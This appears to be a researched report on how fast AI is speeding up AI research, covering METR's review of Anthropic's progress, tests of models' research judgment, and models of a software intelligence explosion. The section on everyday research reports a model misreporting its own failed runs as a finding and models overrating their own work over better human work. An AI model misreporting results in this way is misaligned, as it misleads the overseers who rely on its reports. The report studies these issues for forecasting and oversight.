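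*Over eight months of progress in two*, an analysis of the same jump, considers whether Mythos scored so well because Anthropic used an unusually large amount of compute to train it. If so, later models could fall back towards the old trend. Its guess of about 10²⁷ training operations would fit the industry's long-term trend but could still be high for Anthropic. METR has much stronger evidence on this point because it saw the company's actual figures for training compute, and it is confident that faster growth in compute did not cause the acceleration.

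The other explanation in that analysis is that Anthropic tunes its models to its internal tests, which would raise their scores without making them equally better at other work. METR found that the acceleration fell from 1.9 to 1.4 when it included models from all developers, and it offers two possible reasons. Anthropic's older models may have been better than their scores suggested, making the later rise look too steep. Alternatively, Anthropic may tune its models to tests less than its competitors do, in which case the combined figure is probably less reliable. Outsiders could learn more by giving old and new models from several developers the same tests, which no company had seen during training.

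There is also evidence that progress sped up while people still did nearly all of the research. In Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated*, three of four measures of ability showed faster progress than a single straight trend from 2023 would predict. Two separate trends fit the data best, one for ordinary models and one for reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. Reasoning models started higher and improved about two to three times as fast. A new way of training models apparently caused the acceleration.

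This affects METR's comparison because its baseline, from March 2024 to October 2025, covers both Anthropic's last models without extended reasoning and its first ones with it. If progress was slow in the first part and faster in the second, the average understates how fast Anthropic was already progressing by the autumn of 2025. The increase since then would be real but smaller than 1.9. METR lists an unusually slow historical rate among the reasons its estimate could be too high.

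### How much of the acceleration AI caused

METR guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the current acceleration, but stressed that it was substantially uncertain. It thought other factors had probably contributed to the first part of the rise, in late 2025. METR also found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training on its own, though Anthropic researchers described "signs of life". So if AI has doubled the pace, it has done so mainly by making people more productive.

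Lifland and colleagues at the AI Futures Project combined METR's two estimates. If progress is twice as fast and AI accounts for 80% of the change, they estimate that AI alone has made progress about 1.7 times as fast. The figure surprised them. Less than three months earlier, under even the most aggressive version of their forecasting model, the chance of an effect that large by November was below 4%. The safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times during 2026, according to Mowshowitz. Either these forecasters had badly underestimated the effect of AI, or METR's estimate is too high.

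One reason for caution is that researchers would need to be much more productive to double the pace of progress. Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, ran the calculation from the coding example in reverse. Suppose again that better methods and more training compute each contributed half of past progress, or one unit a year. If compute still contributes one unit, methods must contribute three to double the total from two to four. If the rate of discovery rises with the square root of researchers' output, tripling that rate requires nine times the output. Allowing for uncertainty about the first step, Cotra estimates that researchers would need to produce four to nine times as much.

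The same assumptions give very different answers across METR's range:

| Pace of progress compared with before | Required speed-up in finding better methods | Required researcher uplift |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3 times (low end of METR's range) | 1.6 times | 2.6 times |
| 1.7 times (AI's share, by Lifland and colleagues' estimate) | 2.4 times | 5.8 times |
| 2 times (METR's best estimate) | 3 times | 9 times |
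| 3 times (high end of METR's range) | 5 times | 25 times |

Cotra thinks the uplift today may need to be around ten, because researchers find the easiest improvements first and each later one takes more work. She compares an uplift of ten to every researcher living through ten days for each day in the outside world. That would help much more than having ten times as many researchers, who would get in each other's way.

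She points out that Anthropic's staff informally report an uplift of about 12 from the company's internal models, close to her figure. This agreement is weaker support than it looks, because her calculation depends heavily on the assumption that researchers and experiment compute matter equally, and the staff's estimates have the same weakness as the March poll. If the staff overestimate their uplift by half, the true figure is eight, which would still fit METR's best estimate. If the true figure is only about three, her calculation supports an estimate near the low end of METR's range.

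Even the low end, 1.3 times the old pace, would be a notable change, since developers would make 13 months of progress in ten. But it would give governments and safety researchers far more time to prepare than a doubling would, and it is much closer to what sceptics of rapid acceleration expect.

### The evidence Anthropic redacted

Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from METR's assessment. According to METR, Anthropic removed a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative for its conclusions. Anthropic said the redactions targeted information "that could accelerate other AI developers". METR was free to state its main conclusions about risk, and published a table describing in general terms what it had seen but could not discuss. The missing material includes estimates of algorithmic progress, important intermediate measures, and details about bottlenecks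 and forecasts.

Anthropic's explanation seems reasonable, since a chart of which methods had saved the most compute would be valuable to a competitor. But while readers can examine the evidence from AECI, the redactions force them to take much of the rest on trust. This problem is worst for the estimate that AI caused 80% of the acceleration, because Anthropic redacted the reasons for it, as Cotra notes.

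Mowshowitz takes METR to imply that the redacted evidence makes a stronger case than the published evidence. That may be true, but METR also writes that much of the redacted material had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were very unsure what to make of it. METR's conclusion is the judgment of informed outsiders who had seen more than the public. It therefore deserves more weight than a company's own claim, but less than a result that others can reproduce.

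How much weight it deserves also depends on METR's independence. METR took no money from Anthropic. It disclosed that one team member had discussed a job with the company and turned down an offer, and it had a colleague without that conflict review the person's work. METR also acknowledged that it could lose access to companies in future if it criticized redactions, a pressure that is harder to remove, but it published the criticism anyway.

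Anthropic also controlled what METR could investigate. Midway through the assessment, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its compute between safety research and improving capabilities, before METR had reached a conclusion. As a result, METR did not verify the safety compute figures that Anthropic published in September. The main estimate is not undermined, because the check had little to do with the pace of progress.

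### What the public could see before November

Anthropic said in August, in the public version of its risk report, that AI had significantly sped up its research, but by less than a factor of two. According to Brinsa, a private version that METR was able to read gave details that public readers could not see. Its central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this was more likely to be too high than too low, but wrote that a speed-up above two seemed plausible. From figures in the private version, METR calculated that one of the company's leading indicators implied a speed-up of 1.97.

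The public statement may have been true, but "roughly two" would have been more informative, as METR suggested. The difference matters because Anthropic's threshold for dramatic acceleration, which includes a factor of two, determines how the company describes its own risk. METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the risk of catastrophe from the mid-July models was low, but judged it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

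By November, when Anthropic told investors it might soon meet this threshold, Cotra thought it already had. Whether it had depends partly on the baseline. Anthropic's threshold uses the fastest sustained rate of progress from before AI contributed much, while METR compared the past year with the whole period from March 2024 to October 2025. If progress was unusually fast during part of that period, Anthropic could be progressing at twice METR's baseline rate and still fall short of its own threshold.

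Outsiders can test public models, but these tests are becoming less informative. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) concluded from METR's tests of public models that the abilities that matter for AI research are improving fast and getting harder to measure. A test that a model nearly always passes cannot show how much better the next model is, and harder tests take longer to build and to compare with human performance. Public tests also miss unreleased models, whose scores ruled out a single jump at Mythos.

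Independent accounts of work inside the companies remain scarce. The TIME article *A New Report Sheds Light on the Secretive Race* (Perrigo, 2026) described an October 2026 report on their efforts to build self-improving AI as "a rare look". Surveys and interviews can show what researchers do with AI and what they believe about it, but not how fast the models improve.

### A measurement that would settle it

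The most useful measurement would be the compute a developer needs to reach a fixed level of ability, recorded every few months over several years. It would separate the effect of better methods from that of larger training runs. By Cotra's reasoning, a doubling in the pace of progress requires the compute needed to fall about two to three times as fast as before. If it is falling at its old rate, the rise in AECI has some other cause, such as closer tuning to the tests. Anthropic already has something like this measurement, since METR has seen its estimates of algorithmic progress. Anthropic could let METR publish only the ratio of the current rate to the 2024 rate, which would help competitors far less than revealing the methods themselves.

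That ratio would show whether methods were improving faster, but not whether AI was the reason. To find out, a developer could randomly assign some research teams to use only year-old models for two months. Outside evaluators would compare how much compute each group's improvements saved. Large improvements are rare, so the test would need many teams, and the developer would have to keep those with older models from borrowing results from colleagues with newer ones. The test would also slow down part of the company's research, and the more AI helps, the greater the slowdown would be.

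## Can models take over research judgment?

Research judgment, which researchers often call taste, is the skill of choosing problems and experiments and knowing which results to trust. Much of the dispute about self-improving AI depends on whether models can learn it. As long as people must make these decisions, research can go only as fast as they decide, however quickly agents write the code. If models learn to decide well, a developer could leave the whole cycle to them, with each model directing the work on its successor.

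Judgment also determines how much a company learns from its compute. Suppose one of ten ideas will improve the next model, and testing each idea takes 1,000 chips for a week. A researcher who tests the ideas in random order needs five and a half weeks on average to find the good one, while one who can rule out eight bad ideas in advance needs a week and a half. For this reason *TastyBench*, a proposal for measuring taste in language models, treats taste as a multiplier on compute. It uses "tactical taste" to mean skill at designing experiments that distinguish between hypotheses and at interpreting ambiguous results. Choosing which problems to run experiments on also takes judgment.

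### Experiments with a fixed goal

Models can already outdo skilled people at some experiments when someone else has set the goal. In the speed test that Anthropic gives each new Claude model, Mythos Preview made a small model's training code about 52 times faster, while a skilled researcher makes it 4 times faster in four to eight hours.

Anthropic warns against reading that factor as a speedup of its real training. The test also covers only speed. Faster code produces the same model sooner, and a program can check that the output is still correct. But a researcher choosing a new mix of data has to predict from small trials whether it will produce a better model at a hundred times the size, because no program can check that in advance.

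METR uses a similar task, Budget NanoGPT Speedrun, which is a constrained version of a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. It was one of five tasks on which METR (2026) tested Claude Opus 5.5 in September. Largely because of strong results on that task, METR (2026) judged Claude Mythos 5.2 a substantial step above Fable 5.1 at work with checkable answers. METR was uncertain whether Mythos 5.2 could fully automate AI research but thought it unlikely. Anthropic supplied some of the information behind this judgment and had the chance to edit the published summary before METR approved it.

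People also get more done on such tasks with newer models. In METR's pilot study *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), participants trying to speed up a training script worked 1.8 times as fast with Fable 5 as with Opus 4.6. METR again chose the script and the goal.

### What a longer time horizon means

The best-known evidence that models can handle bigger pieces of work is the time horizon. To calculate it, METR pays skilled professionals to attempt a set of tasks and averages the times of those who succeed. It then runs a model on the same tasks and fits a curve to the results. In its simplest form, the curve gives the chance of success as p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b), where t is the time a person needs, b sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer, and h is the 50% time horizon, the task length at which p = 1/2.

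Anthropic reports that the time horizon once doubled about every seven months and more recently about every four. METR estimated that Mythos Preview had a horizon of at least 16 hours, near the limit of what METR's tasks could measure. If the horizon was 16 hours in April 2026 and kept doubling every four months, it would reach 64 hours, or eight working days, by December. If the trend holds, Anthropic expects that in 2027 models will be able to complete tasks that take a person weeks.

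The estimates have become much less precise now that models pass nearly every task. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the tasks METR used until this autumn. Cotra (2026) pointed out in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that even the 12-hour estimate for Opus 4.6 had a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. At the recent doubling rate, going from the lower bound to the upper would take more than 14 months.

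Longer tasks would help, but METR then has to find out how long they take people. When METR (2026) enlarged its set of tasks in January, only 5 of the 31 long tasks had a measured human time. The rest relied on estimates, because paying several experts to spend days on one task is expensive and some of the experts fail.

ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, tested how much the uncertainty about human times matters by adding it to METR's calculation. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, but a systematic error in the human times could make any one horizon 2.3 times too long or too short. The trend is therefore more trustworthy than the latest horizon estimate. One untested possibility is that METR hired more skilled people for the harder tasks, which would make those tasks look shorter than they are and the growth in horizons look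 too slow.

Doubling the time horizon also doesn't always represent the same increase in difficulty. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 models and found that tasks that take a person 30 minutes were hardly more difficult for AI than tasks that take two minutes. Above 30 minutes, difficulty rose steadily with each doubling of length. A model's jump from 3 to 30 minutes was therefore much easier than the next jump, from 30 minutes to 5 hours. This makes some of the early growth less impressive, but it cannot explain the growth since early 2025, because the best models had passed 30 minutes by then.

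For research judgment, the kind of task matters more than its length, so an agent with a time horizon of several weeks might still be unable to decide what to work on. METR's older tasks are self-contained, with clear instructions and automatic scoring. METR likens them to work a new hire or freelancer could do, since neither the model nor the person knows the project's history. It has also found that agents do worse on messier tasks and score substantially lower when people grade the work as a whole.

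### METR's tasks without clear answers

In METR's November 2026 update, Kinniment and colleagues tried to cover more of this work by adding open-ended tasks and tasks that would take people far longer. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises reporting by MIT Technology Review, models' abilities continued to grow exponentially on tasks with checkable answers, but models did worse on tasks that need judgment.

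In one of these tasks, models had to design a new test of AI ability. This is realistic AI research, because developers need good tests to know whether a change has improved a model. METR's staff scored the designs and considered none of them useful. In another task, models rated philosophical arguments less well than people did.

Models have still improved at designing tests. METR rated recent ones such as Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" and models from a year earlier "clearly below the bar". This fits the staff's verdict only if the bar is lower than the standard a design must meet for METR to use it. A borderline design could be a reasonable first draft that an expert would rather replace than repair.

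Matt Putz, who worked on the update, expects trends on such tasks to remain hard to establish. Experts have to read every design, may disagree, and may change their standards as they see better designs. Automatically scored tasks have none of these problems, so the evidence on judgment will probably stay thinner than the evidence on coding, even as models improve at both.

### Choosing the next step

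Anthropic has tested judgment in a form that is easier to score. It collected 129 moments from the first three months of 2026 when a researcher, working with Claude on an open-ended problem, took what turned out to be a detour. Anthropic gave various Claude models the session up to that point and had them propose a next step. A separate Claude, which could see how the session ended, judged whether the model or the researcher had made the better choice. Opus 4.5, the best model in November 2025, was judged to have made the better choice 51% of the time, and Mythos Preview 64% in April 2026.

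Because the researcher had made a poor choice in all 129 moments, almost any alternative had an advantage. Anthropic therefore ran the test again on 127 moments when the researcher's next move had been strong. The models' suggestions were better only about 20% of the time. If the 64% and 20% rates held generally, a model that replaced a researcher would choose better than the researcher most of the time only if more than two-thirds of the researcher's choices were poor. The test gives more support for using a model as a second opinion than as a replacement, but then someone must recognise which opinion is right.

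The improvement from 51% to 64% is probably real but could be much smaller or larger than 13 points. With 129 moments, chance alone could move either score by about eight points. A Claude judge might also give higher scores to Claude's writing style, though the 20% result is somewhat reassuring because it shows that the judge did not favour Claude every time. More fundamentally, nobody carried out the models' suggestions, so a step could win the comparison even if it would have failed in practice.

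### Agents that ran a whole project

Anthropic's agents have also completed a research project with real experiments. The problem was whether a weak AI model can reliably supervise a stronger one, a small-scale version of people supervising AI more capable than themselves. The strong model learns from the weak one's answers, some of which are wrong. The floor is the weak model's performance alone, and the ceiling is the strong model's performance after training on correct answers. A method's score is the share of the gap between them that it recovers, or (result − floor) / (ceiling − floor).

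Two researchers recovered about 23% of the gap in about a week, while a team of Claude agents recovered 97%. If the gap ran from 60% to 80% correct answers, the researchers' method would score 64.6% and the agents' 79.4%. The agents proposed hypotheses, designed all the experiments and shared their findings with each other. They worked for 800 hours in total and used about $18,000 of compute.

The comparison favored the agents in some ways. Two people working ordinary hours would have put in about 80 hours between them, a tenth of the agents' time. People had also chosen the problem and decided how to score it, so the agents could always check whether an experiment had brought them closer to the goal. But the extra hours would matter little to a company if agents cost $22.50 an hour and could all work at once. The project shows that agents can search for a method as well as carry one out.

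The agents' result did not transfer cleanly to models the size of those Anthropic sells. Many ideas in AI research work on small models but fail on large ones, and good researchers try to predict which will work on both. The agents optimized a score on small models, and the experiment did not test whether they could make such predictions. It is therefore strong evidence that they can explore a well-defined problem, but it gives little evidence that they know which discoveries matter.

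### Agreeing with experienced researchers

Another test, Anthropic's TASTE benchmark, relies on researchers' opinions rather than a measure of progress. It consists of 92 pairs of proposals for AI safety research, all generated with Claude Opus 4.6. A model has to predict which proposal in each pair experienced researchers prefer. Anthropic estimates that human researchers agree with the benchmark's answers 77% of the time, while guessing would get about half right. Fable 5, the best model tested, scored 60% with the most reasoning effort and 48% with little.

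Researchers also found this hard. Their first ratings matched other researchers' ratings only 53% of the time, barely better than chance. Agreement improved after they discussed their ratings and after Anthropic kept only the comparisons they felt confident about. Nobody ran the proposed studies to see which would teach researchers more, so a model could disagree with the experts and be right. The low score shows only that Fable 5 doesn't yet share experienced researchers' taste.

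### Judgment in everyday research

In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) gave models tasks that Epoch AI's own staff do, such as planning a research project, analysing data and designing a graphic. They graded the results by the standards they apply to employees. In October the top-scoring models, Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of those standards on average. Epoch AI would have rejected or revised all of the work if an employee had submitted it.

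The mistakes were often failures of judgment. When GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models, it allowed them too few tokens, and 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then reported these failures as an important finding about the models' abilities. The experiments had otherwise run as planned, but a person who trusted the report would have drawn a false conclusion from them. Hong and colleagues also found that models could suggest promising research directions but struggled to turn them into workable experiments.

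In November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported that none of six models met Epoch AI's standard on any task. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% and Fable 5.2 82%, although they scored about the same on Epoch AI's index of standard tests. Two Claude models did match a contractor at analysing a data centre. In research tasks, models tended to reuse existing ideas, settle for their first attempt and miss the most important findings.

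The models also preferred their own work to better work by people. This is a serious weakness in any process where AI judges AI, because a model that overrates its own experiments could pass bad results to its successor. It is also a reason to have human judges check Anthropic's next-step results.

Epoch AI studies the AI industry and does not train frontier models, so its tasks represent only part of what a developer's researchers do. Grading by hand is also slow, which limits the number of tasks. A failed attempt can still contain useful work. An 82% draft may save an employee hours if the mistakes are easy to find, but very little time if the employee has to repeat the analysis to find them.

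Models can pass this threshold quickly. Epoch AI removed a basic chart-making task from its test because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first try, and Epoch now partly automates that step in its daily work. The best average score rose by 17 points between the October and November reports, assuming the tasks and grading stayed the same. At that rate the test would soon be too easy, though the last few points may be the hardest to gain because they include those lost to mistakes that take judgment to avoid.

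### How often OpenAI's researchers step in

People intervened in more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks drawn from everyday work at OpenAI. The published rate includes everything from supplying a missing file to rejecting the agent's whole approach, without separating them, though only the latter shows that the agent lacked judgment.

OpenAI's October figures show agents succeeding unaided on 46% of two-to-four-hour tasks and 35% of four-to-eight-hour tasks. If the typical lengths are three and six hours, METR's curve gives a rough time horizon of a little over two hours for 50% unaided success and about 15 minutes for 80%. Six months earlier, Mythos Preview had reached at least 16 hours at 50% reliability on METR's own tasks.

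Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, makes a similar comparison using data from OpenAI and Google. He estimates that, at 80% reliability, the time horizons implied by models' test scores are 33 times as long as those for work inside OpenAI and 41 times as long as those for work inside Google. He attributes the gap to the messiness of real work and concludes that forecasts based on test scores, such as AI 2027, greatly overstate what AI can do.

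The gap is real, but a factor of 33 probably exaggerates it. Naam had to convert scores on one set of tests into time horizons on another, which adds uncertainty. He also discusses the possibility that some staff requests are impossible. If more than one request in five were impossible, no model could reach 80% reliability. METR removes such tasks before testing, but a company's daily records would still include them. At the 50% horizon, which is less sensitive to this problem, the gap is closer to eightfold.

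OpenAI's researchers also still delegate little planning to agents, although their use of agents rose in every category of research between January and August. This doesn't show whether models could do the planning. OpenAI wants people to supervise the work, so it has reasons to keep them in charge of planning even if a model plans well. Researchers may also be slower to give up choosing problems because they enjoy it more than fixing code.

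### Why the results differ

Most of these results are compatible because they measure different parts of judgment. Models do best when they can measure their progress with a score, such as the speed of training code or how much of the gap between a weak and a strong model they have recovered. They do worse when they must decide what a good result would look like, as in designing a test for METR or planning a study for Epoch AI. The evidence suggests that models have learned some judgment about how to pursue a clear goal, but not yet how to choose one.

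Some of the remaining difference comes from the human standard used. Anthropic's next-step test compared models with researchers at moments when the researchers were doing badly. Epoch AI held models to the standard of employees who know what their employer wants. A model may fall short of an insider partly because it lacks the insider's background knowledge. Developers could narrow that gap by giving the model years of internal notes and results, which is much easier than teaching it a new skill.

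In Anthropic's safety project, agents designed a long series of experiments and did far better than two researchers, but at Epoch AI, models settled for their first attempts and misread their own results. The score in Anthropic's project may have helped by showing the agents how much of the gap was left, while an agent without a score can stop whenever it thinks it has finished. If so, software that grades each attempt and sends the agent back to work could fix part of the problem. Epoch AI could test this by letting models revise their work after each grade.

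It is also unclear how models would learn to choose goals. Reinforcement learning needs many attempts that can be scored reliably, and a company may not know for a year whether it chose the right research direction. It makes few such choices and never sees what would have happened if it had chosen differently. But developers do have records of thousands of smaller projects, and could train models to predict which of them succeeded. The rise from 51% to 64% on Anthropic's next-step test gives some reason to think models can get better at the smaller choices.

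Anthropic thinks research taste may be just another ability that models lack for a while and then acquire, like explaining why a joke is funny, which language models once did badly. Even if models never acquire it, Anthropic expects research to speed up as people spend their time setting directions and agents do the rest. But OpenAI notes that the tasks hardest to automate will take up more of researchers' time and limit progress. METR estimates that Anthropic's models now improve about twice as fast, so AI doesn't need to take over judgment to have a large effect.

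### A result that would show it

A model will have taken over research judgment when a developer's best researchers can no longer improve on its choices. The clearest evidence of this would come from decisions inside a company. High scores on another benchmark would not establish it, because the people who built the benchmark would have chosen the problems.

For example, a model and a lead researcher could each write down what a project should do next, including whether to drop it. When they disagreed, a coin toss would decide whose choice the team followed. A year later, reviewers who did not know the toss results would check which choices had led to improvements that worked in a full-size training run. If the model's choices did at least as well as the best researchers', having people make these choices would no longer add anything.

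This would take a large experiment because most research ideas fail. Suppose 10% of the researchers' choices led to a lasting improvement and 15% of the model's did. To detect that difference reliably, the company would need to settle nearly 700 disagreements in the researchers' favour and as many in the model's. A frontier developer makes enough small decisions to run such a test, though it would have to let some teams follow advice their leaders thought was wrong.

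The largest decisions are too rare for this method. A company may choose a new way of training its models only once in several years, as the industry did with reasoning models. For such decisions, the best available evidence would be a record of forecasts made before anyone ran the experiments. A model would have to predict which of several expensive directions would succeed, and do so more accurately than the people who now choose them. Developers could start keeping that record today, with an outside group such as METR holding the sealed predictions.

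## Would the gains compound or run into limits?

If models learned to make good research decisions, a developer could hand all its research to them. Progress would jump once, because AI researchers would be faster and more numerous than human ones. It would keep accelerating only if each improvement brought the next one sooner. A better model can do more research, but the easiest improvements are found first and later ones take more work. If the extra research outweighs the growing difficulty, AI methods improve faster and faster, even without more or better chips. Researchers call this a software intelligence explosion.

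### When each gain brings the next one sooner

Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, imagine an AI researcher that writes one paper a month. Two papers contain enough ideas to double the efficiency of AI software, so after two months the same chips can run two such researchers. If the next doubling takes three papers, the two researchers write them in a month and a half, and progress speeds up. If it takes six, they need three months, and progress slows down. If it takes four, they need two months again, and the pace stays the same.

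If AI does all the research, and its effort grows in proportion to software efficiency, it works twice as fast each time efficiency doubles. Progress then accelerates as long as each doubling takes less than twice as much work as the one before. Economists use r for the number of times efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort (all the research ever done in the field) doubles. To double efficiency, researchers must multiply cumulative effort by 2^(1/r), so each doubling takes 2^(1/r) times as much new work as the last. Since the AI also works twice as fast after each doubling, the time per doubling changes by a factor of 2^(1/r) / 2, or 2^((1−r)/r).

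If the first doubling takes six months and r is 1.5, the second needs 1.59 times as much work. The workforce is twice as large by then, so the second doubling takes about 4.8 months, or 21% less time. If r is 0.7, the second doubling needs 2.69 times as much work and takes about 8.1 months, or 35% more time.

| Doubling | r = 0.7 | r = 1 | r = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 6 months | 6 months | 6 months |
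| Second | 8.1 months | 6 months | 4.8 months |
| Third | 10.9 months | 6 months | 3.8 months |
| Fourth | 14.6 months | 6 months | 3.0 months |

After two years, software would be 128 times as efficient in the fast case and just under eight times as efficient in the slow one. In the fast case, the doubling times add up to only about 29 months, at which point the formula gives infinite efficiency. Real software can't become infinitely efficient, so at least one of the assumptions must fail before then.

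The formula's most important assumption is that compute stays fixed. In reality developers would keep buying chips, which would speed up progress. But with fixed compute, a growing number of AI researchers would have to share the same chips for their experiments, and the formula leaves this out. It also assumes that doubling the number of copies doubles the research, although some would duplicate each other's work. It assumes that every new method takes effect at once, without waiting for a new model to be trained, and that r stays constant however far software has advanced.

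The six-month starting point is only an illustration. Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson think that AI able to do all AI research might start with a doubling time of about a month. Even with r at 0.7, software would then improve about 30-fold in the first year, which they very roughly equate to the current yearly gain from better software and more hardware together. So even a slowing process could deliver a year of progress at today's pace, and it would start from AI that can already do its developers' jobs.

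### Estimates of r

Researchers can estimate r before AI research is fully automated, because the same definition applies to past research by people. The simplest method is to divide the growth rate of efficiency by the growth rate of cumulative research effort. If efficiency doubles every nine months and cumulative effort doubles every twelve, r is about 1.3.

The best data come from image recognition, where Epoch AI estimated r at 1.4, with a likely range of 0.8 to 2.4. Epoch measured research effort by counting the people who wrote relevant papers, so a student counted as much as a leading scientist. Its central estimates for other kinds of software ranged from 0.8 for computer chess to 3.5 for programs that solve logic problems.

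Eth and Davidson raised the figure for language models to between 1 and 4, because training efficiency captures only some of the ways models improve. They then cut it to between 0.5 and 2, because researchers had used ever more compute to make the past gains. They put the chance of a software intelligence explosion at 30% to 60% if hardware stayed fixed and nobody deliberately slowed progress.

Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, made the adjustments one at a time:

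| Consideration | Estimate of r after including it |
|---|---|
| Image recognition, from Epoch AI | 1.4 |
| More efficient training also makes models more capable | 2.8 |
| Developers improve models after pretraining too | 4 |
| Compute for experiments stops growing | 3 |
| Researchers can no longer look for easy gains at new scales of hardware | 1.7 |
| Improvements get harder to find before AI takes over the research | 1.2 |

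The last figure is close to the first only because large upward and downward adjustments nearly cancel out. One of these, the doubling from 1.4 to 2.8, is based on small machine learning experiments, which suggest a factor of about 1.7, and on studies of human productivity, which suggest about 2.5. Without that doubling, the other adjustments would bring r down to 0.6, and progress would slow from the start.

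Davidson and Houlden used a range of 0.4 to 3.6 in their calculations, which gives about a 60% chance that progress would accelerate at first. The measured value of 1.4 cannot settle whether it would, because the answer depends mostly on judgments about how language models under fixed compute differ from image recognition under growing compute.

### How fast and how far

To estimate how much progress might accelerate, Davidson and Houlden simulated a company that replaces each of its researchers with 30 equally capable AI systems that think 30 times as fast. This gives the company 900 times as much thinking, but progress speeds up by far less. In one simple calculation, having 30 copies makes software improve 2.8 times as fast, and having them think 30 times as fast multiplies that by 5.5, for a total speedup of about 15 times. Surveys of researchers and other methods gave figures from 5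 upward. The simulation used a range of 2 to 32, with a median of 8.

They estimated about a 60% chance of more than three years of AI progress within one year, and about a 20% chance of more than ten. Three years is roughly the time from GPT-2 to ChatGPT, or from ChatGPT to OpenAI's reasoning model o3. These are years of total progress, about half of which they attribute to growing compute. If compute stayed fixed, better software would have to supply that half too, so three years of total progress would require six years' worth of software progress.

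No program can do unlimited work on a given set of chips, so r must eventually fall to zero. Davidson and Houlden put that limit between 6 and 16 factors of ten beyond the first AI that can do all AI research. They base the estimate partly on a comparison with people, whose learning up to adulthood takes perhaps 10²⁴ operations. They assume that the first such AI would take 10²⁸ to train, so matching the brain would make training 10,000 times as efficient.

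The rest of the estimate is about how much better a learning method could be than the brain. People learn from little data relative to the size of their brains, and an AI researcher spends most of a lifetime learning things that have nothing to do with AI. Davidson and Houlden admit this part involves a fair amount of guesswork. With their median value of r, progress speeds up until training is a few factors of ten more efficient, then slows.

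This is less extreme than the scenario in AI 2027. Davidson and Houlden estimate only about a 20% chance of an explosion faster than that one. Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett, co-founders of Mechanize, expect much less. They doubt that a software intelligence explosion would continue past a tenfold gain. By Davidson and Houlden's measure, compute and methods together have recently improved AI about tenfold every year. If Erdil and Barnett are right, the explosion would bring forward about a year of progress, which governments could absorb far more easily than a decade's worth.

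### The slowest step sets the pace

The formula applies only once AI does all the research. Until then, Amdahl's law limits the gains. If AI speeds up a share p of the work by a factor of s, the whole job goes 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s) times as fast. When AI makes 90% of the work ten times as fast, the whole job goes about 5.3 times as fast. Even if that 90% took no time, the remaining 10% would take as long as before, so the whole job could go at most ten times as fast.

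Human code review has already become such a bottleneck at Anthropic, and the company has seen the same thing outside engineering. Its staff now come up with many more ideas, tools and projects than it can pursue. Making ideas even easier to generate would not help, because someone has to choose among them.

People also work to remove bottlenecks. At Anthropic, Claude now reviews code as well as writing it. If AI could speed up 99% of the work tenfold, instead of 90%, the overall gain would rise from 5.3 to 9.2 times, and the ceiling from 10 to 100. People can also move to the remaining tasks. Eth and Davidson point out that if AI did 95% of the tasks, researchers could put about 20 times as much effort into the other 5%.

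Adding workers speeds up some tasks more than others. Twenty reviewers can read 20 code changes at once, but 20 people cannot make one difficult decision 20 times faster than one person. Amdahl's law predicts a series of delays, each lasting until people or AI find a way around it. Progress would stay limited only if neither could speed up some necessary task, most likely research judgment.

Anthropic expects the pace would depend on the available compute and how quickly AI found more efficient methods if AI took over that too.

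### Can more researchers make up for scarce chips?

An AI researcher with an idea still needs chips to test it. Erdil told Transformer in 2025 that automating research effort would be useful but would not by itself produce an enormous advance. Davidson, who takes a software intelligence explosion much more seriously, called limited compute the strongest objection to it.

Economists use the elasticity of substitution to measure how well one input can replace another. If research labour and compute for experiments matter equally at first, and a developer then gets 100 times as much labour but no more compute, the effect on research speed depends on this elasticity. With an elasticity of 2, research goes about 30 times as fast, because clever planning can replace many experiments. With an elasticity of 1, it goes ten times as fast. With an elasticity of 0.5, it goes just under twice as fast,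 and no amount of extra labour can more than double the original speed.

Davidson and Houlden assumed an elasticity of 1, which they call an important assumption. If the true value is well below 1, the feedback soon stops working, because a better model adds labour but not the resources that labour needs to run experiments.

In 2025 Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to estimate the elasticity of substitution between research labour and compute from about a decade of data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek. Their two specifications gave opposite answers. In the baseline, which counted all research compute, labour and compute were substitutes, so plentiful AI researchers could make up for scarce chips. In the other, which adjusted for the growing size of the most advanced models, the two inputs were complements, each of little use without the other.

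The specifications disagree because one counts experiments of a fixed size and the other counts experiments at full scale. A company with 100 times as much compute can run 100 times as many fixed-size experiments, but if its best models also take 100 times as much compute to train, it can run no more full-scale experiments than before. Which count is right depends on whether researchers can learn what they need from small experiments, and four companies provide too little data to show this.

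There is some evidence that AI research could get more out of limited compute. OpenAI predicted certain properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of the compute. Eth and Davidson argue that as methods become more efficient, each experiment needs less compute, so a fixed set of chips can run more of them. AI systems doing research with time to spare could also check every experiment for bugs before running it and stop it as soon as the result was clear. They could put more work into improving the software around a model, since those changes take little compute to test.

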